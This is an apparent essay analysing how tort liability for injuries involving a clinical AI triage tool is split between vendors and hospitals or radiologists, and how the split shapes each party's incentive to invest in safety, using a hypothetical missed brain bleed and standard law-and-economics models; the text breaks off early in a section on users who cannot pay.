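# How losses are split between AI vendors and professional users, and what the split does to safety incentives

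## Who can be made to pay when a professional and an AI tool cause harm

Doctors, lawyers, drivers and firms now use AI products in work that can injure other people. Tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) determines who owes an injured person money, and contracts and insurance policies then move the cost among the parties that owed it. The two main parties are the vendor, which develops or sells the AI product, and the professional user, the person or institution that relies on it in serving others, such as a radiologist or a hospital. How they split the loss affects whether the victim collects. It also affects safety, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them.

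The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, is openly lobbying over how liability for clinical AI is split. In November 2026 it published a brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Later that month it asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and a patient is still harmed. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

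### A missed bleed

A hypothetical patient arrives at an emergency department with a severe headache. The hospital scans his head and runs the images through an AI triage tool, software that looks for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool rates his scan as normal. The radiologist accepts that reading and reports no bleed, and the patient goes home. By the time he comes back, the bleeding has permanently damaged his brain. His losses come to $1 million.

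The injury is familiar in malpractice law. Carey reports in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that vRad, a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, ranks intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) among the five costliest findings to miss.

The patient may have claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor, and his lawyer will probably bring more than one of them. In most US malpractice actions, the plaintiff sues several parties (Kornhauser 2013, *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*). A patient in Georgia, for example, recently sued a hospital system and teleradiology firms over a misread CT scan (Stempniak, *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*). One expert told Radiology Business that when radiology AI fails, the most likely result is that everyone gets sued and the courts sort it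 out.

The claim against the radiologist is for negligence, so the patient must show that the radiologist owed him a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The standard of care for a doctor is roughly what other specialists would have done. A wrong AI reading does not by itself prove that the radiologist fell below that standard. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software. They write that the patient has to show that following the software was unreasonable. That can be hard, because a tool may work well on some groups of patients and badly on others, and the doctor may have had no way to know which group this patient fell into.

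The hospital can be liable for its own failings. In one case that Mello and Guha describe, patients alleged that an Atlanta hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A hospital that employs the radiologist will usually also be liable for the radiologist's negligence, under the principle of vicarious liability.

Patients have a harder time winning damages from the vendor than from the professional. A patient can allege that the company was negligent in designing or testing the tool, or can try strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was. But courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives advice (Black, Iliadis, Colton and colleagues at the law firm Hogan Lovells, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*).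 Most US states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs who could point only to a wrong output, and not to the design flaw behind it, struggled to sustain their claims. For some medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has reviewed, federal law blocks injury claims under state law.

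The vendor's contract with the clinic can also affect who pays. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama case from 2023, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence left final decisions to the physicians. Other courts have let negligence claims against software developers go ahead, so a patient's chance of winning damages from the developer depends on the state and on the wording of a licence the patient has never seen.

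US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not AI played a part, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), which quotes law professor Brian Sheppard's view that software companies typically have little legal exposure. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports that Mello expects tools that keep a person in the loop to bring more liability to hospitals and practitioners, because a lawyer can tie the error to what that person did.

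### From the insurer's payment to the claim against the vendor

Suppose the patient wins and receives the full $1 million from the radiologist's malpractice insurer. The insurer can try to recover some of that money from the vendor through subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim use its policyholder's rights against anyone else who caused the loss. Its recovery therefore depends on what the radiologist could have recovered.

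A defendant who has paid more than its share usually seeks the excess from another liable party through a claim for contribution. In California, a statute passes this right to a liability insurer that has paid off the judgment. The alternative is indemnity, a duty, usually set by contract, to cover all or part of another party's loss. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate licence terms under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misuse. A radiologist who never signed the licence may have no rights under it.

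Several things can keep an AI vendor from having to pay for a patient's injury. The radiologist's insurer may settle with the patient before any verdict. Most states refuse contribution to a party that settles unless the settlement also ends the other wrongdoer's liability, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. So an insurer that settles for the radiologist alone has often given up its claim against the vendor. To keep that claim, it would have to buy a release for the vendor too and then sue the vendor for part of the price. Deadlines are often short, and in California the insurer must sue within one year of paying the settlement. An insurer with a good claim may also never bring it.

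### Dividing a $1 million loss

When a jury finds several parties at fault, it often assigns each a percentage of the responsibility, called its fault share. Suppose the professional user's share is 67% and the vendor's is 33%. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the radiologist and the hospital as one party with one insurer.

Under several liability (also called proportionate liability), each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. The professional user owes $670,000 and the vendor owes $330,000. If the vendor has gone out of business, the patient collects $670,000 and bears the other $330,000.

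Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. If the award is $1 million and the vendor is 33% at fault, the patient can collect the full amount from the professional user's insurer, which then claims $330,000 in contribution from the vendor. If the vendor cannot pay, the insurer bears the full $1 million. Likewise, if the professional user has no money or insurance, the vendor owes the full $1 million.

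Many states mix the two rules. One common version lets a plaintiff collect the whole award only from a defendant whose share of fault meets a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the professional user, at 67%, can owe the whole award, but the vendor, at 33%, cannot. The table shows the final cost to each party under each rule.

| Rule | Both can pay | Vendor cannot pay | Professional user cannot pay |
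|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | User $670,000; vendor $330,000 | User $670,000; patient $330,000 | Vendor $330,000; patient $670,000 |
| Joint and several, with contribution by fault share | User $670,000; vendor $330,000 | User $1 million | Vendor $1 million |
| Joint and several, no contribution | $1 million on whichever party the patient collects from | User $1 million | Vendor $1 million |
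| Joint and several only at 50% fault or more, with contribution | User $670,000; vendor $330,000 | User $1 million | Vendor $330,000; patient $670,000 |

When both parties can pay and contribution works, the choice of rule does not affect the final split. It matters when one of them is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages owed.

Contribution can also be divided equally instead of by fault. Under the Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act of 1955, a model law that many states have adopted in whole or part, a "pro rata" share means an equal division among the defendants, according to H2O's open legal casebook *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*. The vendor would then owe $500,000 in contribution instead of $330,000.

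Under several liability, how much the patient recovers also depends on whom he sues. In Florida, a defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to a company that is not in the lawsuit, provided the defendant names that company in its pleadings and proves its fault. Our patient might sue only the radiologist because he doubts he could win against a software company. If the jury then assigns 33% of the fault to the vendor, he collects $670,000 and loses the remaining $330,000 unless he can still bring a separate case.

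### Which rule applies where

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven US states, including Alabama and Massachusetts, that keep pure joint and several liability. They list fourteen, including Florida, Georgia and Michigan, under pure several liability, and the other twenty-nine under some modified rule.

These totals are rough. The law firm Kennedys lists fifteen jurisdictions that keep the pure joint rule, but the count depends on how jurisdictions are classified. The modified group is especially mixed. It includes Colorado and Idaho, which apply several liability except in special situations, such as when defendants acted together. Illinois sets its threshold at 25%, so our vendor would be jointly liable there. Iowa sets its threshold at 50% and applies joint liability only to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Texas exempts defendants less than 51% at fault, according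 to *Joint and Several Liability*, a summary by ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits.

In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses but only severally liable for other losses, such as pain and suffering. If $600,000 of our patient's award is for economic losses and the vendor cannot pay, the professional user owes all of that $600,000 plus 67% of the remaining $400,000, or $868,000 in total, and the patient does not recover the other $132,000.

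Medical cases can also follow their own rule. Indiana is a several-liability state but makes an exception for malpractice claims, and it prohibits contribution among wrongdoers. These rules suggest that an Indiana doctor could pay for the vendor's share of the fault and be unable to recover it through contribution. Alabama also generally bars contribution, but in malpractice cases it lets one wrongdoer seek indemnity from another whose negligence was the primary cause. Arkansas counts as a several-liability state, but it makes an exception when one defendant is insolvent and another is more than 10% at fault, as could happen when a hospital's vendor has failed.

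Joint and several liability with contribution is common outside the United States. English courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, as Hall Ellis' *Joint and Several Liability* explains, and a 1978 statute lets the one who pays recover a just share from the others. German law has a similar arrangement. These rules matter only if more than one party is liable, however. In Japan, a 2018 health ministry notification treats medical AI as a "tool" and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

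### Expected payments before the accident

Economists also ask what each party expects to pay if a patient is hurt, because each party decides how careful to be before any harm occurs. In the simplest account, a party takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the payments the party expects to avoid by taking it.

Suppose the vendor could spend $50,000 to test its tool on images from the hospital's older scanners, which would lower the chance of our $1 million injury by ten percentage points. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, so society would be better off if the vendor ran them. A vendor that expects to bear the whole loss would save $100,000 and run the tests. A vendor that expects to bear 33% of the loss, however careful it has been, would save only $33,000 and skip them. This is underdeterrence, where a party skips a precaution that costs less than the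 harm it would prevent.

The opposite error is overdeterrence, in which fear of liability leads a party to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Radiologists might order follow-up scans that few patients need, mainly to protect themselves in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Michael Bernstein, who studies how mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI, has warned of this kind of "defensive medicine". Both errors can occur in the same accident, when the doctor takes too many precautions and the vendor takes too few.

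A vendor's expected payment depends on more than its share of fault. If half of all injured patients never sue, and the vendor would pay 33% in every case that is brought, the testing saves the vendor $16,500. If patients sue only their doctors and malpractice insurers never claim contribution, the testing saves the vendor nothing, whatever percentage a jury would have assigned it. A vendor with few assets also has less to fear from a large judgment, since it cannot pay more than it has.

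The sharing rule affects the expected value of a claim even when every defendant can pay. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) give the example of a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth $50 on average, since the plaintiff has an even chance of collecting $50 from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, a win against either one brings in the full $100. If the two outcomes are independent, the plaintiff has a 75% chance of winning at least once, so the claim is worth $75, and each defendant's expected payment rises from $25 to $37.50. If the defendants always win or lose together, the claim is worth $50 under both rules.

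The vendor's saving from running the tests is $33,000 if it must pay its share of losses no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a vendor that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so running the tests could also free it from liability for the accidents they fail to prevent. Its saving could then be well above $33,000, provided a court can tell how much testing was reasonable.

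## What the standard models say about sharing damages

Since about 1980, economists have studied shared liability by modeling an accident that two parties can each help prevent. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) sets out a simple version. Two injurers each decide how much care to take. More care by either one makes the accident less likely, but each extra unit of care helps less than the one before. The victim can do nothing to prevent the accident. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they consider only average gains and losses.

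Let *x* be the vendor's spending on care and *y* the professional user's. *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident, and *A* is the harm it does in dollars. The expected cost to society is then

*x* + *y* + *P*(*x*, *y*) × *A*

The best levels of care make this sum as small as possible. At that point, the last dollar each party spends on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

### The triage tool over a year

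The missed bleed was a single accident, but a vendor chooses one level of safety for all its customers. Suppose hospitals use the triage tool on 100,000 scans a year, and ten patients suffer injuries costing $1 million each. The expected harm is $10 million a year, or $100 per scan.

The vendor can fix the tool by retraining and testing it on images from older scanners, which costs $2.5 million a year. The fix cuts injuries from ten a year to five, which prevents $5 million of harm and leaves society $2.5 million a year better off.

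For now, we assume that every patient with a valid claim sues, wins and collects. We leave out legal costs, settlements, insolvency and any change in the tool's price.

### Why splitting strict liability weakens the incentive

Under strict liability, a vendor that pays a fixed share *s* of every loss chooses the level of care that minimizes *x* + *s* × *P*(*x*, *y*) × *A*. It saves *s* dollars for each dollar of harm it prevents, so it stops spending when its last dollar prevents 1/*s* dollars of harm. At a 33% share, the vendor stops when another dollar would still prevent about $3 of harm. A professional user with a 67% share stops when another dollar would still prevent about $1.50 of harm.

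The vendor's and the user's shares of the damages add up to 100%, so they cannot both face the full loss. Any fixed split leaves at least one of them with too little reason to take care. Economists call this dilution of liability.

For the triage tool, the vendor's yearly gain from the fix is $5 million times its share of damages. The fix costs $2.5 million a year, so the vendor needs a share above 50% to adopt it. At 33%, it would gain $1.65 million, which is $850,000 less than the fix costs, so it skips the fix and five more patients are injured each year.

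A vendor that bears only part of the losses still takes some precautions. With a 33% share, it takes any precaution that prevents losses of more than about three times its cost. With a 20% share, it would still pay for a $1 million fix that prevents more than $5 million in losses.

It also matters which losses the vendor shares in. A vendor could pay 33% of every loss, or 66% of the five losses that the fix would prevent and nothing towards the other five. Its average share is the same, but in the second case the fix saves it $3.3 million, so it adopts the fix. If courts could trace each injury to the party that caused it, neither party's incentive would be diluted. Golding proves a version of this for accidents that two parties cause separately, such as when two hunters fire and one of the shots hits a bystander. If one hunter fired twice and the other once, a split of two-thirds to one-third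 gives both the right incentive, because each pays for exactly the risk they added.

Splitting damages among more parties further dilutes each one's incentive to take care. Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, gives the example of four bystanders, any one of whom could save a victim from $100 of harm by spending $60. If the law made all four liable in equal shares, each would expect to pay $25 and none would spend the $60. A claim over a clinical AI product might also involve four parties: a model developer, a company that built a product on the model, a hospital and a radiologist.

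In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) concluded that several of the rules that common-law courts use to divide damages are inefficient. Their later encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem using the example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill, where each extra unit of waste does more damage than the last. The firms pay in proportion to the waste they dumped, so if one firm dumps more, the other pays for part of the extra damage.

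*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) uses a formula in which the harm equals the square of the total waste. Suppose two firms split the damages in proportion to their waste. If each dumps 10 units, the harm is 400 and each pays 200. If one firm raises its waste to 15, the harm rises by 225, to 625. That firm's payment rises by only 175, to 375, and the other firm pays the remaining 50 of the increase although its own waste has not changed.

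As a remedy, Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, proposed charging each party for all the harm its own conduct adds. In the landfill case, each firm's 10 units raise the harm from 100 to 400, so each firm would pay 300, and together they would pay 600 for a harm of 400. This gives both firms the right incentive, but tort law usually does not let a victim collect more than the loss. A legislature that wanted this rule would have to send the extra money elsewhere, perhaps to the state as a fine.

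*Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) studies a relationship closer to that of an AI vendor and a hospital. A supplier develops a technology that an industrial operator buys and uses. Only the operator's activity directly causes harm, but the supplier's research makes harm less likely. Neither firm can pay for the whole loss, so they share strict liability. Each firm makes more effort when its share is larger, but no split brings the operator up to the best level of care. The supplier also does too little, unless it has a monopoly and can recover the full value of its safety work through its price. Price also plays a part in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where, in one case, a model provider passes its liability on to its customers through higher access fees.

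Dilution is sometimes a good thing. Dillbary describes campers in a forest, each of whom must spend $40 to avoid starting a fire that would destroy a $90 cabin. Several fires do no more damage than one. Two campers should take care, because it costs them $80 in total, and each will, because $40 is less than a $45 share of the damage. Three campers should not, because care would cost $120 in total, and none will, because a $30 share of the damage is less than $40. Splitting the liability gives the campers the right incentive in both cases. The same could be true of an AI product if preventing one kind of error required costly work by every company in the supply chain. The triage tool is different, because one party can prevent $5 million of harm with a $2.5 million fix.

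### How negligence can restore the incentive

Suppose instead that the vendor is liable only for negligence, and that courts treat the fix as part of reasonable care. A vendor that adopts the fix spends $2.5 million and owes nothing for the five remaining losses, while one that skips it is negligent and, at a 33% share, pays $3.3 million of the $10 million in losses. The vendor therefore adopts the fix, as it would at any share above 25%.

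The fix is worth more to the vendor than under strict liability, because it also ends the vendor's liability for the five injuries it does not prevent.

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) reaches the much more general result that if courts set each party's standard of care at the level that is best for society, both parties will meet it, however the law divides damages between negligent parties. Golding proves this in two steps.

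First, suppose the hospitals meet their standard. A vendor that falls short of its own standard is then the only negligent party and owes the entire loss. Because it would pay for both its own care and all the harm, its cheapest choice is to meet the standard, which is also the best choice for society. The same is true of the hospitals if the vendor meets its standard.

Second, suppose neither side meets its standard. Between them they pay for their own care and for all the harm, which is the total cost to society. The standards were chosen to make that total as low as possible, so it cannot be lower than what the two would spend on meeting them. At least one party would therefore do better by meeting its standard, and once it does, the other would do better by meeting its own.

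*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) gives an example in which both injurers take care despite a lopsided split. Each can take a precaution that costs 20, and the harm is 100. If both are negligent, one pays 90% of the harm and the other pays 10%. The first would rather spend 20 than pay 90, so it takes care. The second would then owe the full 100 if it were negligent, because it would be the only negligent party, so it takes care too.

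So under negligence, a vendor with a small fault share may still have a strong incentive to take care, provided its customers are careful. A vendor with a 10% share would pay $10 million for skipping the fix if the hospitals are careful. If they are careless, it would pay only $1 million and would skip the fix.

Under negligence, the five patients whom the fix does not protect receive nothing if the vendor and the hospitals all met the standard. Liability also gives the vendor no reason to limit how widely hospitals use the tool. Another 10,000 scans would cause half an injury on average, or $500,000 of harm, and the patients would bear all of it.

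### Harm that would have happened anyway

The $3.3 million that the negligent vendor pays includes its share of five injuries that the fix would not have prevented. Courts usually limit liability to harm that would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. If courts could identify the five preventable injuries, a vendor that skipped the fix would owe 33% of $5 million, or $1.65 million. Making the fix would then save the vendor the same amount as under strict liability, so the vendor would skip it.

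The vendor's decision then depends on whether the hospitals were careful too. If they were, the vendor owes the whole $5 million and adopts the fix. The table shows what the vendor saves each year by adopting the fix, which costs $2.5 million in every row.

| Rule | Are the hospitals careless too? | Vendor's saving from the fix | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, vendor pays 100% | Makes no difference | $5 million | Yes |
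| Strict liability, vendor pays 33% | Makes no difference | $1.65 million | No |
| Negligence, liable for all ten injuries | Yes, so vendor pays 33% | $3.3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, liable for all ten injuries | No, so vendor pays 100% | $10 million | Yes |
| Negligence, liable for the five preventable injuries | Yes, so vendor pays 33% | $1.65 million | No |
| Negligence, liable for the five preventable injuries | No, so vendor pays 100% | $5 million | Yes |

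In practice, juries would find the hospitals careless in some cases and careful in others. If the vendor is liable only for the five preventable injuries, it adopts the fix as long as juries blame the hospitals in fewer than about three-quarters of those cases, because above that level its average share falls below 50%. A patient also has to show that his own injury was preventable, and it may be hard to prove that a retrained tool would have caught one particular bleed.

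Lando and Schweizer found a further problem with the but-for test. They imagine two firms that can each pollute a river, where each fish is worth one unit of money. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each firm could prevent its own pollution for 49. Neither should pollute, since prevention would cost 98 in total and save fish worth 100. But if both pollute, each can argue that 70 fish would have died anyway, so it owes only 30. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so neither firm has a reason to stop on its own.

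The river can also stay clean. If one firm is careful, the other would owe 70 for polluting, so it is careful too. Landes and Posner are right that the good outcome is stable under the but-for test, but a bad outcome can also be stable. Lando and Schweizer show that the bad outcome disappears if the negligent parties together always pay the victim's full loss. They suggest letting the parties share liability for the harm that either one would have caused alone.

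A missed bleed could fit this pattern. Say the tool wrongly rates a scan as normal and moves it down the list, and a hurried radiologist later misreads it. The vendor argues that the radiologist would have missed the bleed even with a correct alert. The radiologist argues that, after the delay, even a careful reading would have come too late. If a court accepts both arguments, neither party has to compensate the patient for its mistake.

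### When courts get the standard of care wrong

The results for negligence depend on courts setting the right standard, and the simplest error is to set it too low. Suppose a court accepts a new warning in the user manual as reasonable care. The warning costs the vendor $200,000 and prevents one of ten injuries a year. The vendor adds the warning and owes nothing for the other nine. As Golding points out, a party never has a reason to exceed the standard.

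A standard that is too high can lead to wasted money or to no precaution at all. Suppose courts require a package of measures that costs $4 million and prevents six injuries. The package is excessive because it costs $1.5 million more than the fix and prevents only one more $1 million injury. If a vendor that falls short must pay 50% of the losses, it would owe $5 million, so it buys the package. If its share is 33%, it would owe $3.3 million, so it buys nothing and pays the damages. It does not buy the fix either, because the fix would no longer protect it from liability. A demanding standard can therefore leave patients worse off if the vendor's share is small.

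Courts may also be unable to tell what the vendor did. Golding gives the example of a car maker, which knows how much fuel efficiency it must give up to make a particular model safer. The jury hears one side argue that the loss would have been small and the other that it would have been large, and it never learns the true figure. An AI vendor similarly knows what data it trained on, which tests it skipped and what those tests would have cost. Mello and Guha found that patients struggled when they could point only to a wrong output, which suggests that this information often stays with the vendor.

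The vendor's incentive to take care falls in proportion to the chance that its choice stays hidden. If the hospitals are careful and the vendor is liable only for the five preventable injuries, it would owe $5 million for skipping the fix, so it adopts the fix only if a court is more than 50% likely to discover the omission and hold the vendor liable. If the hospitals are also careless and the vendor would pay 33% of all ten losses, that chance must be above 76%.

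The professional user's choices are usually easier to see than the vendor's. A hospital, for example, records who read a scan and when. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same imbalance in AI systems that act on their own. The person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The paper draws on Steven Shavell's economic work on accident law to argue that a party with no exposure will invest too little in prevention.

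Courts can make some mistakes without distorting the incentive to take care. Golding considers courts that measure care with a random error that neither they nor the parties can predict. Such a court will sometimes blame a party that took proper care. Sharing the damages makes each party less careful, but the chance of avoiding all liability by being a little safer makes it more careful. If the errors are not too large, courts can usually choose a standard at which these two effects cancel out, whatever the split. Landes and Posner had written that allowing for some negligence would not change their conclusions. On this basis, Golding agreed only for the case in which the parties know no more than the court.

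If the parties do know more, the way courts divide damages starts to matter. Golding shows that the best rule that gives a more careful party a smaller share can do better than any fixed percentage. The triage tool illustrates why, even under strict liability. Without the fix, the vendor pays 33% of $10 million, or $3.3 million. Suppose the fix prevents enough injuries to cut losses to $5 million, and adopting it also lowers the vendor's share of each loss. At a 10% share, the vendor pays $500,000 and saves $2.8 million, which is more than the fix's $2.5 million cost, so it adopts the fix. At 20%, it pays $1 million and saves only $2.3 million, so it does not. The break-even share is 16%.

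Golding warns that a badly chosen sliding share can do worse than a fixed one. A sliding share also helps only if juries can see how careful the vendor was. If they blame the vendor just as much for a well-tested tool as for a poorly tested one, the share is fixed in practice.

### When one party's care replaces the other's

Two precautions are substitutes if each is worth less when the other is in place, and complements if each is worth more. Guttel and Leshem show that the difference can reverse the effect of sharing strict liability. They consider a consumer product with two parts made by different companies. A careless company's part is defective two-thirds of the time, and a careful company's part one-third of the time. Care costs each company 16, and an injury costs 90. Courts divide the loss in proportion to these risks, so a careful company pays one-third if the other is careless.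 The table shows the expected harm.

| When the product causes injury | Both careful | One careful | Neither careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both parts are defective (substitutes) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| If either part is defective (complements) | 50 | 70 | 80 |

When the two companies' precautions are substitutes, exactly one company should take care, because the first 16 spent on care prevents 20 of harm and the second 16 prevents only 10. But if only one company takes care, its share of the damages falls from 20 to 6⅔. That saves it 13⅓, which is less than the 16 it spends, and the rest of the benefit goes to the other company. So neither company takes care, and their total cost is 40 instead of 36.

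When the two companies' precautions are complements, neither company should take care, because spending 32 between them would prevent only 30 of harm. But a company that takes care alone cuts its share of the damages from half to a third, and its liability falls from 40 to 23⅓. Spending 16 therefore saves it 16⅔, mostly by shifting liability to the other company. Both end up taking care, and each pays 41 instead of the 40 it would have paid if neither had. Sharing damages can therefore lead to too much care as well as too little, as long as the shares depend on how careful each party was.

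A triage tool and a radiologist who reads every scan independently are closer to substitutes, since a patient is harmed only if both miss a bleed. The vendor's training of the tool and the hospital's upkeep of its scanners may be closer to complements, since the tool needs both good training and clear images to work.

Dilution is especially harmful when precautions are substitutes and one is much cheaper. Suppose hospitals could prevent the same five injuries as the vendor's fix by paying $4 million a year for a second radiologist to check every scan the tool rates as normal. The fix costs $2.5 million, so only the vendor should act. Under strict liability with a 33–67 split, preventing the injuries would save the vendor $1.65 million and the hospitals $3.35 million. Each would save less than its own precaution costs, so neither would act. If the second check cost $3 million, the hospitals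 would pay for it, and society would spend $500,000 more than necessary.

Landes and Posner call these alternative-care cases, and their solution is indemnity, which Dillbary explains moves the entire loss to the party better placed to prevent the accident. In his example, a general contractor could prevent $100 of harm for $60 and its subcontractor could prevent it for $55. If they split the loss equally, neither prevents the harm. If the contractor can recover everything from the subcontractor, the subcontractor spends the $55. An AI vendor that had to indemnify hospitals for errors it could fix more cheaply than they could would face the full $5 million and adopt the fix.

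Negligence can also solve the problem, but only if courts consider the two parties together. The hospitals should not be found negligent for leaving out a second check when the vendor could prevent the same harm for less. A court that looked at the hospitals alone might find them negligent because a $4 million check would have prevented $5 million of harm. The vendor would then pay only 33% of the preventable losses, so it would skip the fix. Dillbary describes a similar case in which a restaurant could have prevented $100 of damage for $70, and its gas supplier could have prevented it for $60. Because both are liable, each expects to pay $50, and neither takes the precaution.

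### Joint and several liability when everyone can pay

According to Kornhauser and Revesz, joint and several liability and several liability dilute incentives equally under strict liability when both parties can pay, because they lead to the same final split of damages.

Under negligence, the two rules can differ. In Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill model, one firm meets the standard and the other dumps too much. Under joint and several liability, the negligent firm pays for all the extra damage, so it has the right incentive. Under several liability, it pays only in proportion to the waste it dumped, so it takes too little care. The rest is attributed to the careful firm, which owes nothing because it was not negligent, so the victim bears that part.

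Suppose the hospitals using the triage tool are careful and the vendor is liable only for the five preventable injuries. Under joint and several liability, the vendor owes $5 million and adopts the fix. If several liability limited its share to 33% of the damages, it would owe $1.65 million and skip the fix, even though it was the only party at fault.

One argument for holding each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss is that some injuries cannot be divided. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of two hunters who both shoot a person, where either shot would have been fatal, so each hunter should face the cost of the death. If one had hit the victim's arm and the other his leg, each could pay for the wound he caused. The brain damage from a missed bleed is also a single injury, and a court cannot assign one part of it to the tool and another to the radiologist.

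Contribution makes less difference than it might seem. Without it, Golding notes, a party's expected share is the probability that the victim sues that party. If patients collect from the vendor in one case out of three and from the hospital in the other two, the vendor's expected share is a third, the same as if a jury had assigned it a third of every loss. Patients may also prefer to sue the more careless party, because they are more likely to win. A vendor can then lower its expected share by being careful, but only if patients can see how careful it was.

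The gap that Kornhauser and Revesz found under several liability depends on how a jury divides responsibility. It disappears if jurors assign percentages only for carelessness, because a careful hospital then gets 0% and the negligent vendor pays everything, as it would under joint and several liability. It returns if jurors give the hospital a percentage because its radiologist signed the report, even though the radiologist did nothing wrong.

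## Whether the price of the tool cancels out the split

The calculations so far held the price of the triage tool fixed. If the price can change, there is a strong argument that how the vendor and the hospitals split the losses has no effect on safety. Hospitals that bear 67% of the losses save $3.35 million a year from the fix, so they should be willing to pay up to that much more for a tool that includes it. The vendor saves $1.65 million directly. If it can also collect the hospitals' saving through the price, it gains the full $5 million, so it will make the fix, which costs $2.5 million.

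Spread over 100,000 scans, the fix costs $25 a scan, and the hospitals would pay up to $33.50 more per scan. If the law put the whole loss on the hospitals, they would pay up to $50 more. If it put the whole loss on the vendor, the hospitals would pay nothing extra, but the vendor would save $50 a scan in damages. The vendor gains $50 a scan in all three cases.

The vendor can cover the cost of the fix without raising its price by the full amount the hospitals save. At a 33% share of the losses, it is $850,000 short. It could make that up by charging $8.50 more per scan, about a quarter of the hospitals' saving.

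The patient has no part in the sale, so the price reflects his injury only if the law makes the hospital or the vendor pay for it. The argument is that liability is still needed, but it does not matter which of them pays.

### A model in which the split makes no difference

Chopard and Musy (2022), in *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors*, work out a version of this argument for medical AI. In their model, two companies sell diagnostic systems to physicians. Each company chooses its system's accuracy and then sets a price. Physicians can see how accurate each system is, and they either buy one or make the diagnosis themselves. If a diagnosis made with AI is wrong, the physician and the company split a fixed payment to the patient.

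Changing how losses are split changes the price of each system but not its accuracy or the vendor's profit on each sale. In our example, if the law moved the hospitals' 67% share to the vendor and the vendor did not make the fix, the price would rise by $67 a scan, the amount the hospitals would no longer expect to pay in damages.

The size of the compensation does matter. When patients receive more, physicians care more about accuracy, so the company with the less accurate system improves it. The other company's system is already as accurate as possible.

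However, accuracy costs nothing in this model, so neither company has to decide, as the vendor does, whether to pay for safety. The weaker company limits its accuracy only because two equally accurate systems would compete on price until neither made a profit. So the model shows that prices can absorb a change in the split, but not that vendors would pay for precautions.

Luan, Singh and Dai find in *AI Bias Liability* that a physician's liability can affect how a company designs its AI. As this liability rises, the physician at first uses the AI less for disadvantaged patients. At higher levels, the company shifts its investment towards closing the accuracy gap between patient groups, and the physician uses the AI more for disadvantaged patients again.

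### What has to be true of the buyer

The price gives the vendor the right incentive only if the hospital can verify that the tool is safer. If the hospital cannot tell a fixed tool from an unfixed one, it has no reason to pay more for a vendor's promise, and the vendor's only gain from fixing the tool is its own saving of $1.65 million.

The hospital must also be able to pay the damages it owes, because a hospital that would go bankrupt after one large judgment gains little from avoiding a second.

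Most hospitals are insured, so their premiums must also track the risk. If an insurer charges the same premium whichever tool the hospital uses, the $3.35 million saving goes to the insurer, and the hospital will not pay for it. In our example, premiums would have to fall by at least $850,000 a year for the hospitals to cover the vendor's shortfall. Chopard and Musy mention this problem as a possible reason why studies have found little connection between liability pressure and the quality of hospital care. They note that physicians may be fully insured and that a malpractice case may not raise their premiums.

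Finally, the vendor must be able to negotiate a deal that rewards it for the extra safety. This is harder when the vendor must spend the money before negotiating, or when hundreds of hospitals benefit from the same fix and each would rather let the others pay.

### Users who cannot pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users can injure other people. In its model, many manufacturers compete on price and safety. Consumers can see how safe each product is, and they decide how much to buy and how carefully to use it.

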